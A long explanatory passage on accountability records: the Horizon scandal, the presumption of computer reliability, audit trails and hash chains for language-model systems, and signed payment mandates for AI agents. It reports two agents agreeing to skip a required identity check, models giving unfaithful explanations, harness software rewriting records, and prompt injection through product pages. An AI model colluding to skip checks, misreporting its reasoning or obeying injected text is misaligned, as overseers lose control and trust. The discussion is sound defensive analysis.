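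The opposite is true if Brown is the problem. Suppose she accepts recommendations to buy shares that a relative already owns, and rejects equally good ones that wouldn't benefit the relative. If her manager trained her well, checked her work and had no reason to suspect her, the manager has probably taken reasonable steps, and the senior managers regime alone would not identify Brown. The regulator could use transaction reports to collect her purchases and compare them with the relative's, but it could see her rejections only if the firm had kept a record of them.

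The two British systems therefore work best together, but neither records the model's part in a trade when the firm names the person who approved it. An extra field for any algorithm that recommended the trade would fix much of this. The firm could then name both Brown and the model without deciding which mattered more, and a regulator could find all 600 purchases with one search. The FCA is trying to reduce the number of fields, so it may not want another. Even without the field, the asset manager could store the model's identifier with each order, along with the recommendations that Brown rejected, and provide them if the regulator asked.

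## The Post Office Horizon scandal: a trusted record that was wrong

Horizon is branch accounting software, not AI. The British Post Office introduced it around 2000 and for about 15 years prosecuted people who ran its branches when Horizon showed money missing. It matters here because courts treated its records as proof of what named people had done. A firm reporting a trade may have to choose which of several real contributors to name, but Horizon's records could implicate someone who had done nothing.

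Most of those people were subpostmasters, who run local branches under contract, often alongside a shop. After 555 of them sued, the High Court examined the software in Mr Justice Fraser's *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (2019).

### From the counter to a criminal charge

Branch staff logged on to Horizon with user names. When a customer bought stamps and paid a gas bill, the person serving entered both items in a "basket" and took the payment. Horizon recorded the sale against that user and counter. In Legacy Horizon, the version in use until 2010, each counter stored its entries as numbered messages and copied them to a data centre. Its successor, Horizon Online, kept branch accounts in a central database. Fujitsu, which ran both versions for the Post Office, also held a record of counter activity in a sealed audit store.

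Every four or five weeks, the subpostmaster counted the branch's cash and stock and entered the totals into Horizon, which compared them with the amounts calculated from its own records. If the records showed £10,000 in cash and the subpostmaster had £9,900, she had to add £100 of her own money. From 2005, she could "settle centrally" shortfalls over £150 by paying the Post Office later or letting it deduct the money from her pay.

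She could not dispute the figure on Horizon, because its designers had deliberately left out a "dispute" button, as the system's chief architect, Torstein Godeseth, testified. She could phone a helpline, but the branch could not trade in the next period until she completed a statement based on Horizon's figures. The statement was an approval step with no option to refuse. Fraser held that nobody could criticise subpostmasters for "accepting" an entry when they had no choice.

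The Post Office could demand the shortfall from the subpostmaster, end their contract and bring its own prosecution. Some subpostmasters who couldn't pay signed statements showing cash they did not have so they could open the next morning. That exposed them to a charge of false accounting, even if the shortfall had never existed.

### Stamps that came back

In late 2010, the Post Office withdrew a £5 savings stamp. One branch had 137 of them, worth £685, and did not remove them from its stock on Horizon before the button for doing so disappeared. It then returned the stamps to the Post Office, which corrected the resulting shortfall. But a software bug put the stamps back into the branch's accounts twice, and by January 2011 Horizon showed a loss of £1,370 for stamps the branch no longer had. About eight branches had similar problems.

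The branch had made the first mistake and the software caused the later ones, but all appeared as shortfalls in the subpostmaster's accounts. Other bugs occurred without any user error. For example, when an engineer replaced a counter in Legacy Horizon, the new machine could reuse message numbers and overwrite transactions it had not yet copied.

The Post Office's own expert accepted strong evidence of at least 12 bugs that had caused lasting errors in branch accounts. Fraser found more, and concluded that Legacy Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that the first version of Horizon Online did not justify the Post Office's confidence in it. The version introduced in 2017 was much better.

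The Post Office's barrister suggested that a subpostmaster was more likely to be struck by lightning than to lose money through a Horizon fault. Fraser disagreed, but even a very low error rate would not have settled a dispute over a particular shortfall. Suppose 10,000 branches each balance their accounts 12 times a year, and the software creates a false shortfall in one balance in 1,000. The software would then produce 120 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes another 120, an unexplained shortfall is as likely to come from the software as from theft.

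Fujitsu's staff knew about many of the faults. One employee wrote in February 2006 that a problem "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". Yet Fujitsu sometimes closed an investigation with a code for user error after its staff had ruled out user error in their notes. A count of those codes would therefore have given the wrong figure for how often subpostmasters were at fault.

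### Entries made in someone else's name

Fujitsu's support staff could remotely insert, change or delete entries in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. Richard Roll, who had worked for Fujitsu in Horizon's early years, testified to this. Before the trial, the two sides disagreed about whether a counter number above 32 would let a subpostmaster recognise such an entry. By the time Fujitsu's witnesses testified, they had accepted Roll's account, and one of them, Godeseth, confirmed that an inserted entry would look as though the subpostmaster had made it.

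Roll worked on Legacy Horizon, so the evidence of disguised entries is strongest for that version. In Horizon Online, Fujitsu staff with privileged accounts could also change branch data without the subpostmaster knowing, but those changes may not all have appeared under the subpostmaster's user name.

The claimants' expert, Jason Coyne, also distinguished between the versions. In his report, *Alan Bates and others v Post Office Limited Coyne 2 Report*, he wrote that support staff could insert "balancing transactions" in Legacy Horizon and that privileged users could do so in Horizon Online. According to a comment on the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's copy, however, the term properly refers only to entries made with one particular tool. Fraser regarded that tool as a "sideshow" because the privileged accounts were more powerful.

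Nobody could say exactly how often Fujitsu had used these powers. It kept no logs of privileged access before 2009. From then until July 2015, the logs recorded when someone logged on and off but not what they did. The experts found even the later logs of little use. The logs showed that staff had used one powerful type of access 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, about once every working day. Fujitsu's witnesses described this as support work but gave few details.

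Fraser found that remote changes had affected some branch accounts, but he did not decide whether they had caused any particular subpostmaster's loss. That was very hard to establish because, for most of the period, there was no useful record of what Fujitsu's staff did. Without one, a subpostmaster could not prove that someone else had made an entry.

### The better record that stayed in the store

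In October 2012, a customer at the Lepton branch in Yorkshire paid a £76.09 phone bill from an £80 cash withdrawal. Credence, a system the Post Office used for management data, indicated that the subpostmaster had reversed the bill payment. He paid the Post Office the £76.09 but denied reversing anything, and he brought in a forensic accountant to protect his reputation. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, checked the audit data and found that the subpostmaster had not reversed the payment.

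Only the sealed audit store showed which keys someone had pressed in a branch. The Post Office had to request this data from Fujitsu, which charged hundreds of pounds for each request above an annual allowance. Checking the facts in a dispute over £76.09 could therefore cost more than the sum at stake. Some Post Office documents suggested the charges had discouraged requests. Fraser did not accept cost as an excuse when the Post Office was suspending, dismissing or prosecuting someone.

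The Post Office relied on Credence in many disputes, although the accountants EY had warned in 2011 that some users could alter its reports without a documented request or approval. The Post Office also depended on Fujitsu to diagnose faults. In an earlier judgment, quoted in a document from the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), Fraser considered the complaint of a subpostmaster, Mrs Stubbs. Her MP had been promised a full investigation, but it seemed to have consisted of Fujitsu asserting that there was "nothing wrong with the kit".

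The table compares the records that could have helped to explain a disputed shortfall.

| Record | Who could consult it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Branch reports and transaction logs | The subpostmaster, for 42 days and later 60 | Could not reveal many of the causes |
| Credence | The Post Office | Did not record every keystroke; wrong at Lepton |
| Audit store | Fujitsu, and the Post Office on request | The Post Office was reluctant to ask for it; some entries were missing or duplicated |
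| Fujitsu's reports of known errors | Fujitsu | Fujitsu disclosed thousands during and after the trial |
| Logs of privileged access | Fujitsu | None before 2009; no record of actions until July 2015 |

Subpostmasters could print their transaction logs, but only on till rolls. One Post Office witness compared the length of a busy branch's roll for a single day to the size of the courtroom. In an early case, a subpostmaster reported a problem that had left a shortfall of £323.32. By the time Fujitsu's specialists received the report, the system had archived the branch's data, and the specialists told the subpostmaster to supply more details, such as the transaction number.

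### A law that assumed the computer was right

English law had once required more of prosecutors. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, they could use a statement from a computer-produced document only if they showed that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use of the computer had made it inaccurate, and that "at all material times the computer was operating properly".

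In 1997, the Law Commission recommended repealing this section, and Parliament did so through the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999. The repeal took effect in 2000 and left a common-law presumption that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence that it was not. SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) traces the present position to the 1999 Act. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports that the Post Office had supported the repeal, which made its private prosecutions easier.

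The barrister Paul Marshall, who acted for many subpostmasters, argues that the Law Commission wrongly assumed that operators can see most computer errors and cause most of them. Horizon is a counterexample to both assumptions. Fraser found that the software did not alert subpostmasters to its bugs, some of which went undiscovered for years, and no operator put the savings stamps back into the accounts.

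In theory, a defendant could rebut the presumption with evidence of a fault, but the useful evidence was in Fujitsu's error reports and audit store. A member of the House of Lords, writing in Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill*, says this put the burden of proof on "those least able to provide it". A subpostmaster could show the court a shortfall and deny taking the money, but that would not distinguish an innocent person from a thief.

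Sources disagree about how much the presumption contributed to the convictions. Solicitors Journal says the Post Office used it to convict over 700 subpostmasters. Boing Boing's blog post *Courts in UK may stop treating computer data as legally infallible* (2024) says that prosecutors apparently did not invoke it in the Horizon cases but that it affected those cases anyway. The second account is plausible, because a prosecutor who doesn't expect to have to prove that a computer works has little reason to collect evidence about it, even if nobody mentions the presumption in court.

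### Convictions overturned, and £1.7 billion paid

Courts began overturning Horizon convictions in December 2020, a year after Fraser's judgment. Parliament quashed most of the rest through the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024. Published totals vary with what they count:

- Solicitors Journal gives over 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015.
- Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals* puts the number covered by the 2024 legislation at around 900.
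- Lloyd, in *Post Office scandal*, reports that around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted. Some went to prison, and some took their own lives.

Many more people lost money or their livelihoods without being convicted. By 30 September 2026, compensation schemes had paid about £1,731 million to over 14,000 claimants and settled 87 per cent of the claims received, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. People with quashed convictions have until 31 July 2027 to apply to their scheme.

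In July 2025, the public inquiry published the first volume of its final report, which covers the scandal's human impact. According to Solicitors Journal, evidence to the inquiry has shown that the Post Office knew of bugs that operators could not see and did not disclose them to the subpostmasters it was prosecuting. The government tracks the inquiry's recommendations on a public dashboard, last updated on 13 October 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry*, 2026).

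The 2024 Act does not cover convictions based on Capture, accounting software that some branches used between 1992 and 2000. A 2024 report by the consultancy Kroll found that Capture, too, was probably faulty. In May 2026, the Post Office was contesting two Capture appeals and a third appeal involving another early system, although its chairman had told MPs he favoured legislation to overturn such convictions. The government has since announced an independent investigation into pre-Horizon software.

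### How much proof to demand

Section 69 was in force for almost all the time Capture was in use, so restoring it might not prevent another scandal. The Post Office could have met such a rule by calling a witness to say that the system was sound. The Ministry of Justice's January 2025 press release, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, makes a similar point. It blames the Horizon convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and says no change to the presumption could stop people from misleading a court. Still, a rule that made someone vouch for the system would at least give the defence a person to cross-examine.

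The best argument for the presumption is the cost of doing without it. Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025) points out that computer evidence appears in everything from complex frauds to large numbers of driving cases. A fraud trial can involve thousands of digital documents. If prosecutors had to prove that every phone, camera and server worked properly, the expert evidence in a speeding case could cost more than the fine. The Ministry of Justice warns that such a requirement could also delay cases.

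The call for evidence announced in the press release concerned the presumption in England and Wales and ran from 21 January to 15 April 2025. The ministry asked whether the law should distinguish ordinary digital material, such as text messages, from evidence that software generates. That distinction would exempt much routine evidence, but not a speed camera's reading. In September 2026, the government's web page for the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) still listed the call as closed and gave no outcome.

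Members of the House of Lords had already proposed an amendment to let courts ask whoever submits computer evidence how reliable it is. Alistair Kelman and James Christie sent the ministry a joint response, which the barrister Mason (2025) describes as important in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*. In *recommendations to government*, Kelman says that their amendment would be very short and would pay for itself.

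Fraser expected the Post Office to check the audit store when a subpostmaster seriously disputed the accounts, but not for every correction. It has issued over 100,000 corrections to branch accounts every year since 2006. A criminal court could also limit the burden this way. It would accept computer evidence until a defendant disputed it, and then require the prosecutor to produce the original log and list the known faults and everyone who could have changed the data.

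The cost would then depend largely on the number of real disputes. Some guilty defendants would dispute sound records to cause delay, so a judge would need the power to reject a challenge with no substance. But the threshold for a valid challenge would have to be low. It should be enough for a defendant to say "I did not make that entry", because an innocent person may know nothing more.

### What the person named needs

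The audit store was designed to prevent anyone from changing an entry once it was inside. If Fujitsu's staff had inserted a false entry under a subpostmaster's name before then, the store would have preserved it. Cryptographic methods can make later changes easier to detect, but they can't show whether an entry was true when it was stored either.

A name beside every entry helped the Post Office blame subpostmasters for faults in a system that it and Fujitsu controlled, which is a fair criticism of per-decision records. But the Lepton subpostmaster cleared his name with a more detailed record of the same kind, and Fraser relied heavily on Fujitsu's reports of individual faults. The subpostmasters' main difficulty was that the organisations accusing them held the records that could have helped them.

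The invented lender could put its loan officer in the same position. Suppose its log records that she approved a fraudulent loan at 14:07, when she says she was at lunch. Her user name and the time aren't enough to establish whether she approved it. She would need to know which device the approval came from, who could act through her account or write to the log, what those people did that day, and whether the software had previously recorded approvals that nobody gave.

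The lender can produce this evidence only if it recorded it before the dispute. It must also keep the evidence long enough and let the officer or an independent expert examine it. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is longer than the 60 days subpostmasters had under Horizon, but the Act leaves the logs with the company. The lender could also send the officer a daily list of the decisions recorded under her name and let her mark any she did not make. This would cost little, and her objection would be on file before anyone accused her.

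## An audit trail built for language-model systems

The Lepton subpostmaster cleared his name because Horizon's designers had arranged to store every keystroke long before anyone accused him. A company that uses a language model also has to decide in advance what to keep. The model's answers depend on its version, the instructions the company gives it, the documents it can look up and the settings that control how much its wording varies. The company may change any of these from week to week.

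*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording these changes, and the human decisions behind them, in one log. Companies often already have much of this information, but it is scattered across test results, configuration files and emails. After a complaint, they may be unable to work out which version was running or who approved it.

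### From choosing a model to handling complaints

The log starts when the company chooses a model, or earlier if it trains its own.

| Stage | Technical entries | Human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model | Name, version, source and licence | Intended and excluded uses; who will own the system |
| Adapting and testing it | Training data, settings and test results | Permission to use the data; approval to release, with any conditions |
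| Putting it into service | Live version, instructions, settings and safety filters | The decision to go live; who may change the system or undo a change |
| Running it | Usage, regular checks, triggered filters and incidents | Who assessed an incident, what evidence they used and what they did |

Human decisions have three types of entry:

- An *approval* authorises something, such as using a dataset or offering the system to more customers.
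- A *risk waiver* allows an exception to a normal control, for a limited time or purpose.
- An *attestation* states that something is true, for example that testing is complete.

Each of these entries records the person responsible for the decision, their reasons, any conditions, and links to evidence such as a risk assessment. It uses the same identifiers as the technical entries, so one search finds both a change to the model and the approval for it. An industry could add its own rules, such as requiring approval before any system goes live.

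The design has three parts. *Emitters* are small pieces of code that write a log entry for each event in the company's existing tools. The *append-only store* takes new entries and makes changes to old ones detectable. The *auditor's interface* lets an investigator search the log, compare two versions of a system, check for alterations and export evidence. The log can also record who exported what.

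### Unsuitable mortgage advice

In one of the paper's scenarios, a bank adapts a language model to answer customers' questions about mortgages. The bank's model risk committee approves the choice of model and the training data, and human loan officers keep formal authority over lending. Months later, a customer follows the assistant's guidance, and the bank's underwriters say the recommended mortgage is unsuitable for the customer's income and risk profile. A loan officer passes on the complaint.

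Investigators could search the trail for entries around the date of the conversation. They would find which version of the assistant was live, what instructions and settings it had, which customers could use it, and who had approved the release or any exceptions. They would still have to read other records and interview staff to find out why this customer got bad advice. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that a trail can establish the order of events without showing that one caused another.

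The trail has much more about the people who released the assistant than about anyone who dealt with the customer.

| Question | Whoever approved the release | The underwriter who assessed the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | Named in the approval | No entry type for this decision |
| What did they see? | Test reports and risk assessments, through links | Not recorded |
| What could they do? | Conditions they set, but not whether they could have refused | Not recorded |
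| Did they examine the case? | Their stated reasons | Not recorded |
| Did it make a difference? | Whether the release followed the approval | Not recorded |

Ojewale and colleagues say a trail should link the model's outputs to the decisions they influence, but they don't define an entry for that link. Their scenario about an assistant that drafts doctors' notes has the same gap. They say investigators need to know how often clinicians accepted its drafts with few changes, but the trail they describe shows only whether the hospital required clinicians to review the drafts.

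The format allows extensions, so the lender could add an entry type for its loan officers. As it stands, the design mainly suits people who would hold a system's owner responsible, because its best evidence is about how the organisation chose, tested and released the system.

### A working version without a field trial

Ojewale and colleagues also published a small open-source Python library. A few added lines of code make a training program record its settings and results, or a web service record each request and response. A separate tool lets staff enter approvals, waivers and attestations without changing the application's code. Another function checks the records for alterations.

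This shows that the three parts can work with common software. The paper reports no measurements of speed, no trial inside an organisation and no test with auditors, and it leaves field studies to future research. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a median added delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a related system, which checks and records an AI agent's actions before they happen. Reading the log may take more work than writing it, since a busy system can produce millions of entries.

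The library's log is also weak evidence of who acted. Whoever runs the approval tool enters the name of the person responsible for the decision, and the resulting entry has no digital signature. A junior engineer could therefore enter the chief risk officer's name, and no one could tell from the log alone.

### How a hash chain exposes a change

A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a good hashing method, nobody can feasibly find two pieces of data with the same hash. The library uses SHA-256, whose hashes are usually written as 64 characters.

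In a *hash chain*, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Three entries from the loan example might look like this, with invented four-character hashes to keep them readable.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00:00, model recommends refusing the loan | START | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:00:06, officer confirms the refusal | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | 10:05:00, software sends the letter | a94b | 52d0 |

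The program calculates each entry's hash from its content and the previous entry's hash. Suppose a manager changes the time in entry 2 to 10:04:06 to make the six-second review look longer. The checking program recalculates that entry's hash and gets e3f7, which doesn't match the stored a94b.

The manager could replace a94b with e3f7 in entry 2. But entry 3 still has a94b as its previous hash, so the break moves there. If he corrects that too, entry 3's own hash, 52d0, changes, and he has to update every later entry the same way. The system in *aiAuthZ* (2026) also numbers its entries, so its checker can distinguish a missing entry from a changed one or a broken link.

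A program can rewrite all the later entries in seconds, even if there are a million of them. Calculating a hash needs no secret, so a hash chain alone offers little protection against someone who can replace the whole file.

A *digital signature* adds a secret, the signer's private key, which creates signatures that anyone can check with the matching public key. If the loan officer signs entry 2 with a private key that only her device holds, the manager can't create a valid signature for the altered time. But if the lender's server holds her key, whoever controls the server can sign for her.

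### Records that pass the check and are still wrong

A hash chain protects an entry only after it is added, so it protects a false entry just as well as a true one. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this with a *harness*, the software that runs an AI agent, carries out its requests and writes the record. They made the harness omit the model's reply from its record in 14 runs and add a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The harness's own hash chain passed the check in all 28 runs.

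A stolen key causes a similar problem. The thief's signatures are mathematically as valid as the owner's, so a log could show the loan officer doing something she never did, as Horizon could with a subpostmaster. The lender can cancel the key once it discovers the theft, but it needs reliable timestamps to work out which signatures came earlier.

Someone can also remove entries from the end without breaking the chain. If the manager deletes entry 3, entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes an assistant that can view a user's screen, acknowledges that its checker accepts a log that is empty or has its end cut off. Ojewale and colleagues are too optimistic when they say replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has truncated the log. Their checker counts the entries, but the count helps only someone who knows how many there should be.

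The hardest case is a log that its owner has rebuilt from the beginning, with new hashes and, if the owner holds the keys, new signatures. Nian and colleagues rank protection in four grades: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. A rebuilt log could get the top grade because their scale does not include evidence held by someone else.

### Giving a copy of the hash to an outsider

The remedy is to publish a *checkpoint*, usually the newest hash in the log, where the owner can't change it. If the lender sends 52d0 to an auditor at the end of the day, a rebuilt log will produce a different hash for entry 3, and the auditor will notice without having to see any applicant's data.

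Several 2026 designs use outside timestamping services, which sign a hash together with the time they received it. *Mandato* (2026) proposes using officially qualified services in the EU, because EU law would then presume the integrity of the checkpoints, meaning that they had not changed since they were timestamped. The presumption would not extend to whether the entries were true.

The best-known public system of this kind is Certificate Transparency, which monitors the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. An issuer that is hacked or makes a mistake could give a criminal a certificate for a bank's website. Issuers therefore submit certificates to public append-only logs, where the bank can look for any it didn't request.

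These logs combine hashes in a *Merkle tree*. The program hashes each entry. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this step until one hash remains. That hash, called the root, is the checkpoint. To prove that one certificate is among a million, the log needs to supply only about 20 other hashes. An outside observer can also check that a new version of the log contains everything in the old one.

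A log's operator could show different versions to different people, so observers need to compare their checkpoints. The lender could help by attaching each day's checkpoint to the list of decisions it sends its loan officers, which would give hundreds of employees copies that the lender couldn't take back. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) recommends recording checkpoints on a blockchain, a database that many parties maintain together, but says other outside services could do the same job. It warns that an append-only log under the operator's control still requires people to trust the operator.

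A checkpoint gives no protection until it is published. If the lender publishes one at midnight, the manager has all day to change the time of the review. Hourly checkpoints would give him less time.

### Events that never reach the log

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that protects log entries with hashes and outside checkpoints. The system can protect only the events that reach it, and the paper explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Every design so far has the same limitation, including the one by Ojewale and colleagues, in which auditors can verify a log only against itself.

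*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives an invented example of a firm whose AI agent emails documents to outsiders. The agent's signed log passes the check and contains three emails, but the firm's mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through, recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have bypassed its log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. The gateway's record can't show which of these happened, but without it nobody would have known about the fourth email.

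Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit, assuming that the organisation under audit can leave out actions but doesn't invent them. If an unlogged violation would leave every independent record unchanged, signatures cannot justify a claim that all actions followed the rules. One proven violation can disprove such a claim, but confirming the claim requires a record that would have shown any violation.

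This problem arises in practice even when no one is dishonest. Dai and colleagues examined 16 systems for building AI agents and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. One popular programming agent, SWE-agent, rejected replies in which the model asked for several actions at once, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. With one model, requests were missing from its records in 19 of 28 runs, though each record looked complete.

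Reading records more carefully doesn't reliably reveal alterations. When Dai and colleagues made one alteration in each of 115 records, one AI reader detected 49 per cent of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the originals. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, detected 37 per cent and wrongly flagged 10 per cent.

A *second writer* was far more effective. This independent program recorded the traffic between the harness and the model and what the agent did on the computer. Dai and colleagues compared the two records under rules fixed in advance, finding 64 of 66 alterations and raising no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The tests involved programming tasks of at most seven minutes, so they may not show how well the method would work in a bank.

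The second writer also has to record data at its source, before other software can change it. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before showing it to the model, so the record of what the model saw contained the same false result. Only the separate record of what had run on the computer revealed the change. Likewise, if a lender's software displays a false income figure, a saved copy of the officer's screen will contain that figure, so the auditor also needs the payslip or the employer's data.

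Certificate Transparency logs get much of their completeness from browser enforcement. Major browsers reject most new public certificates that lack signed evidence that a log has received them, so issuers have a strong reason to submit them. The lender could similarly make its mailing system block any letter that lacks a receipt from an independently run log. An officer could still refuse someone by phone without creating a log entry, but every letter sent through that system would have one.

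### Advice, reasons and lost model versions

Some influences on a decision have no obvious second party to record them. The loan officer might ask a colleague about an applicant over lunch, paste the file into a chatbot on her own phone, or remember her manager saying that the branch had approved too many loans. The lender could ask her to list any outside help, but the list would depend on her memory and honesty. Recording every conversation to fill the gap would be grossly disproportionate.

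The time of an entry can also mislead. If a committee approves a model on Monday and an assistant records the decision on Thursday, even a perfectly protected log will show Thursday. The design by Ojewale and colleagues can link to the committee's minutes, but someone still has to keep and attach them.

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes "decision journals" that store an agent's reasoning alongside human approvals. But a model's explanation of its steps may not reflect what drove its answer, so its stated reasons need separate treatment. Ojewale and colleagues cite research on such unfaithful explanations.

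The log proves only that the model wrote an explanation, not that the explanation is accurate. For example, a model might write that it recommends refusing a loan because the applicant has changed jobs often. The lender could test this by changing the job history and running the model again. If the recommendation stays the same, but changes when the lender changes the postcode, the stated reason was probably not the main one.

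An example record from Cheng and colleagues shows how such text can affect human oversight. A company requires a person's approval after its email agent drafts a message, and a language model decides whether that approval is due yet. In the example, the model decides correctly and explains why. If it decided wrongly, nobody might receive the approval request, and the log could still contain a plausible reason for not sending it. The example illustrates their framework and was not an evaluation.

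Tests that run a model again also require the old version. A supplier may withdraw it or change it without changing its name, and many language models vary their wording even when nothing has changed. The bank should therefore keep what the assistant wrote. By default, the library by Ojewale and colleagues can store only hashes of the request and response, with an optional short preview, to limit the sensitive data it holds. A hash can confirm that a saved conversation is genuine but can't recreate a deleted one.

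Keeping a complete record conflicts with protecting privacy. *aiAuthZ* encrypts personal details separately from the chain and later erases them, while keeping the hashes and the outcome. The lender could then prove that it refused a loan at 10:00:06 and that nobody had changed the entry, but it could no longer show what the officer had in front of her. A legal duty to keep logs doesn't settle how long to keep these more revealing details.

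### Linking one company's log to another's

If the lender rents its model, some of the missing evidence may be in the supplier's log, but the supplier may not want to share its test data or technical details. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the supplier instead provide a *signed pointer*, which gives the location and number of a log entry and a few harmless facts, such as the model's version and hash.

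Suppose the supplier releases a new version in June. The lender copies the pointer into its own log when it starts using that version. If an applicant complains in October, an auditor can use the pointer to request the full entry from the supplier. If the pointer includes the entry's hash, the auditor can also check that the supplier hasn't changed the entry. The auditor would also know that the supplier's entry came before the lender's, even if the companies' clocks disagreed, because the lender couldn't have copied the hash of an entry that didn't exist yet.

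The lender still needs a contractual right to see the entry itself. But if the supplier claims the entry never existed, its signature on the pointer is evidence against that claim.

Links between records are harder to maintain when software passes work along automatically. Nian and colleagues describe one agent that gives a task to another, which then uses an outside tool that returns sensitive data. The log shows the second agent's request to the tool but not who started the task or how the agent chose the tool. To keep the records linked, every system in the sequence would have to record a shared reference number and pass it on.

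In the example of the company's email agent, one message has no reference number or link to an approval, and the company has lost the approval system's log for that hour. Zhao and colleagues classify the case as undecidable because the lost log might have contained an approval. The company has failed to keep a record, but an auditor can't conclude that the agent broke the rule.

Another company's log can also provide outside evidence. Dai and colleagues retrieved a model provider's copies of 708 exchanges and found that every one matched their independent record exactly. The provider's copies would help the lender prove what it sent and received, but they would be less convincing in a dispute about whether the provider's model was at fault.

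### A human owner for every machine account

The bank's trail may show who approved the mortgage assistant, but that person could have left the bank by the time a customer complains. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) starts from *machine identities*, the accounts, keys and other credentials that programs use to log in. These outnumber human identities in companies by more than 80 to one, and many have no clear owner.

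Their proposal, the Machine Identity Governance Taxonomy, requires a registry that lists each AI identity's designated human owner, purpose, access rights, creation date and next review date. A tamper-evident log records each identity's significant actions. If the bank's assistant reads a file it shouldn't, investigators can look up the logged identity in the registry to find the person accountable for it.

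| | Ojewale and colleagues | Kurtz and Krawiecka |
|---|---|---|
| Main unit | A model or deployment and its history | An account or credential that an AI system uses |
| Person named | Whoever approved, waived or attested to something | The owner responsible for the identity |
| What the name shows | Who took responsibility for a past decision | Who must answer for the system, even without acting |
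| Evidence so far | A working library, but no field study | An implementation plan that nobody has tested over time |

The registry resembles the British senior managers regime, applied to individual accounts. In both, a recorded name isn't evidence that a person took part in any particular decision.

Kurtz and Krawiecka want owners to be genuinely accountable and warn against oversight in name only. But one of their measures of success for the first six months of their plan is whether more than 90 per cent of active AI identities have an owner. A bank could reach that figure by assigning 5,000 accounts to one manager who understands none of them. A more useful measure would be whether each owner can switch the agent off, has reviewed its access recently and has time to investigate its errors.

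They also discuss hardware that can prove which code an agent is running. This could help the lender show that a particular model version produced a score, but not that the score was right. A language model can also behave unpredictably even on verified hardware. In one experiment they cite, two agents agreed to skip part of an identity check that their instructions required. Kurtz and Krawiecka conclude that separate software must enforce such checks.

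The two proposals would work well together if each log entry included the agent's identity and its owner's name at that time. The registry alone might show only the current owner, who could have taken over the mortgage assistant the day before the complaint arrived.

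## AI agents that pay: signed records of what a person authorised

A registry of owners can show who must answer for an AI agent, but not whether anyone authorised a particular action it took. This matters most when agents can spend money. For example, a customer might ask an agent on Monday to buy two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale. By Friday, the agent may have compared seats on a dozen websites, chosen a seller and paid. The customer took part only at the start, so there was no approval just before the purchase to record.

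One answer is to have the customer sign, in advance, a record of what the agent may buy and for how much. The agent has to present this record before anyone accepts the payment. Like the lender's credit committee, the customer sets limits before any individual decision is made, but her limits cover one task and her own money.

### Two mandates

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in without passwords. The specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, relies on *mandates*, digitally signed statements of what an agent may do.

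A *checkout mandate* covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A *payment mandate* covers the amount, the payee and the card or account, and goes to the companies that handle the money. Either type can be open or closed. A *closed* mandate authorises one finished basket at one price, while an *open* mandate sets conditions for a purchase the agent has yet to find. The closed checkout mandate and the closed payment mandate both contain a hash of the merchant's offer, so an investigator can match them later.

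The agent drafts the mandates, and the customer approves them on a *trusted surface*, a screen run by ordinary software with no language model. A *credential provider*, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandate before it releases payment details. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats every language model as a potential attacker because it assumes that nobody can yet prevent *prompt injection*. In such an attack, text that a model reads, such as text on a product page, tricks it into following a stranger's instructions.

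| Record | Who signs if the customer confirms the purchase | Who signs if the agent buys later |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant's offer | Merchant | Merchant |
| Open mandates | Not needed | Customer, or the agent's provider for her |
| Closed mandates | Customer, or the agent's provider for her | Agent |
| Checkout receipt | Merchant | Merchant |
| Payment receipt | Merchant's payment processor | Merchant's payment processor |

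The customer can sign with a digital credential, such as one from her bank. Otherwise, the company that provides the agent asks her to confirm in its own app and then signs with its own key. In that case, the merchant's only evidence that she agreed is the company's signature. The company must make sure the agent can't use the key by itself.

### A rabbit, confirmed on the spot

In one example in the documentation, a customer uses an agent to buy an adult Holland Lop rabbit for $150. The agent finds the rabbit and the merchant signs an offer. The customer sees the merchant's name, the item, the quantity and the total on a confirmation screen. She approves, perhaps with a fingerprint, and her credential signs both closed mandates.

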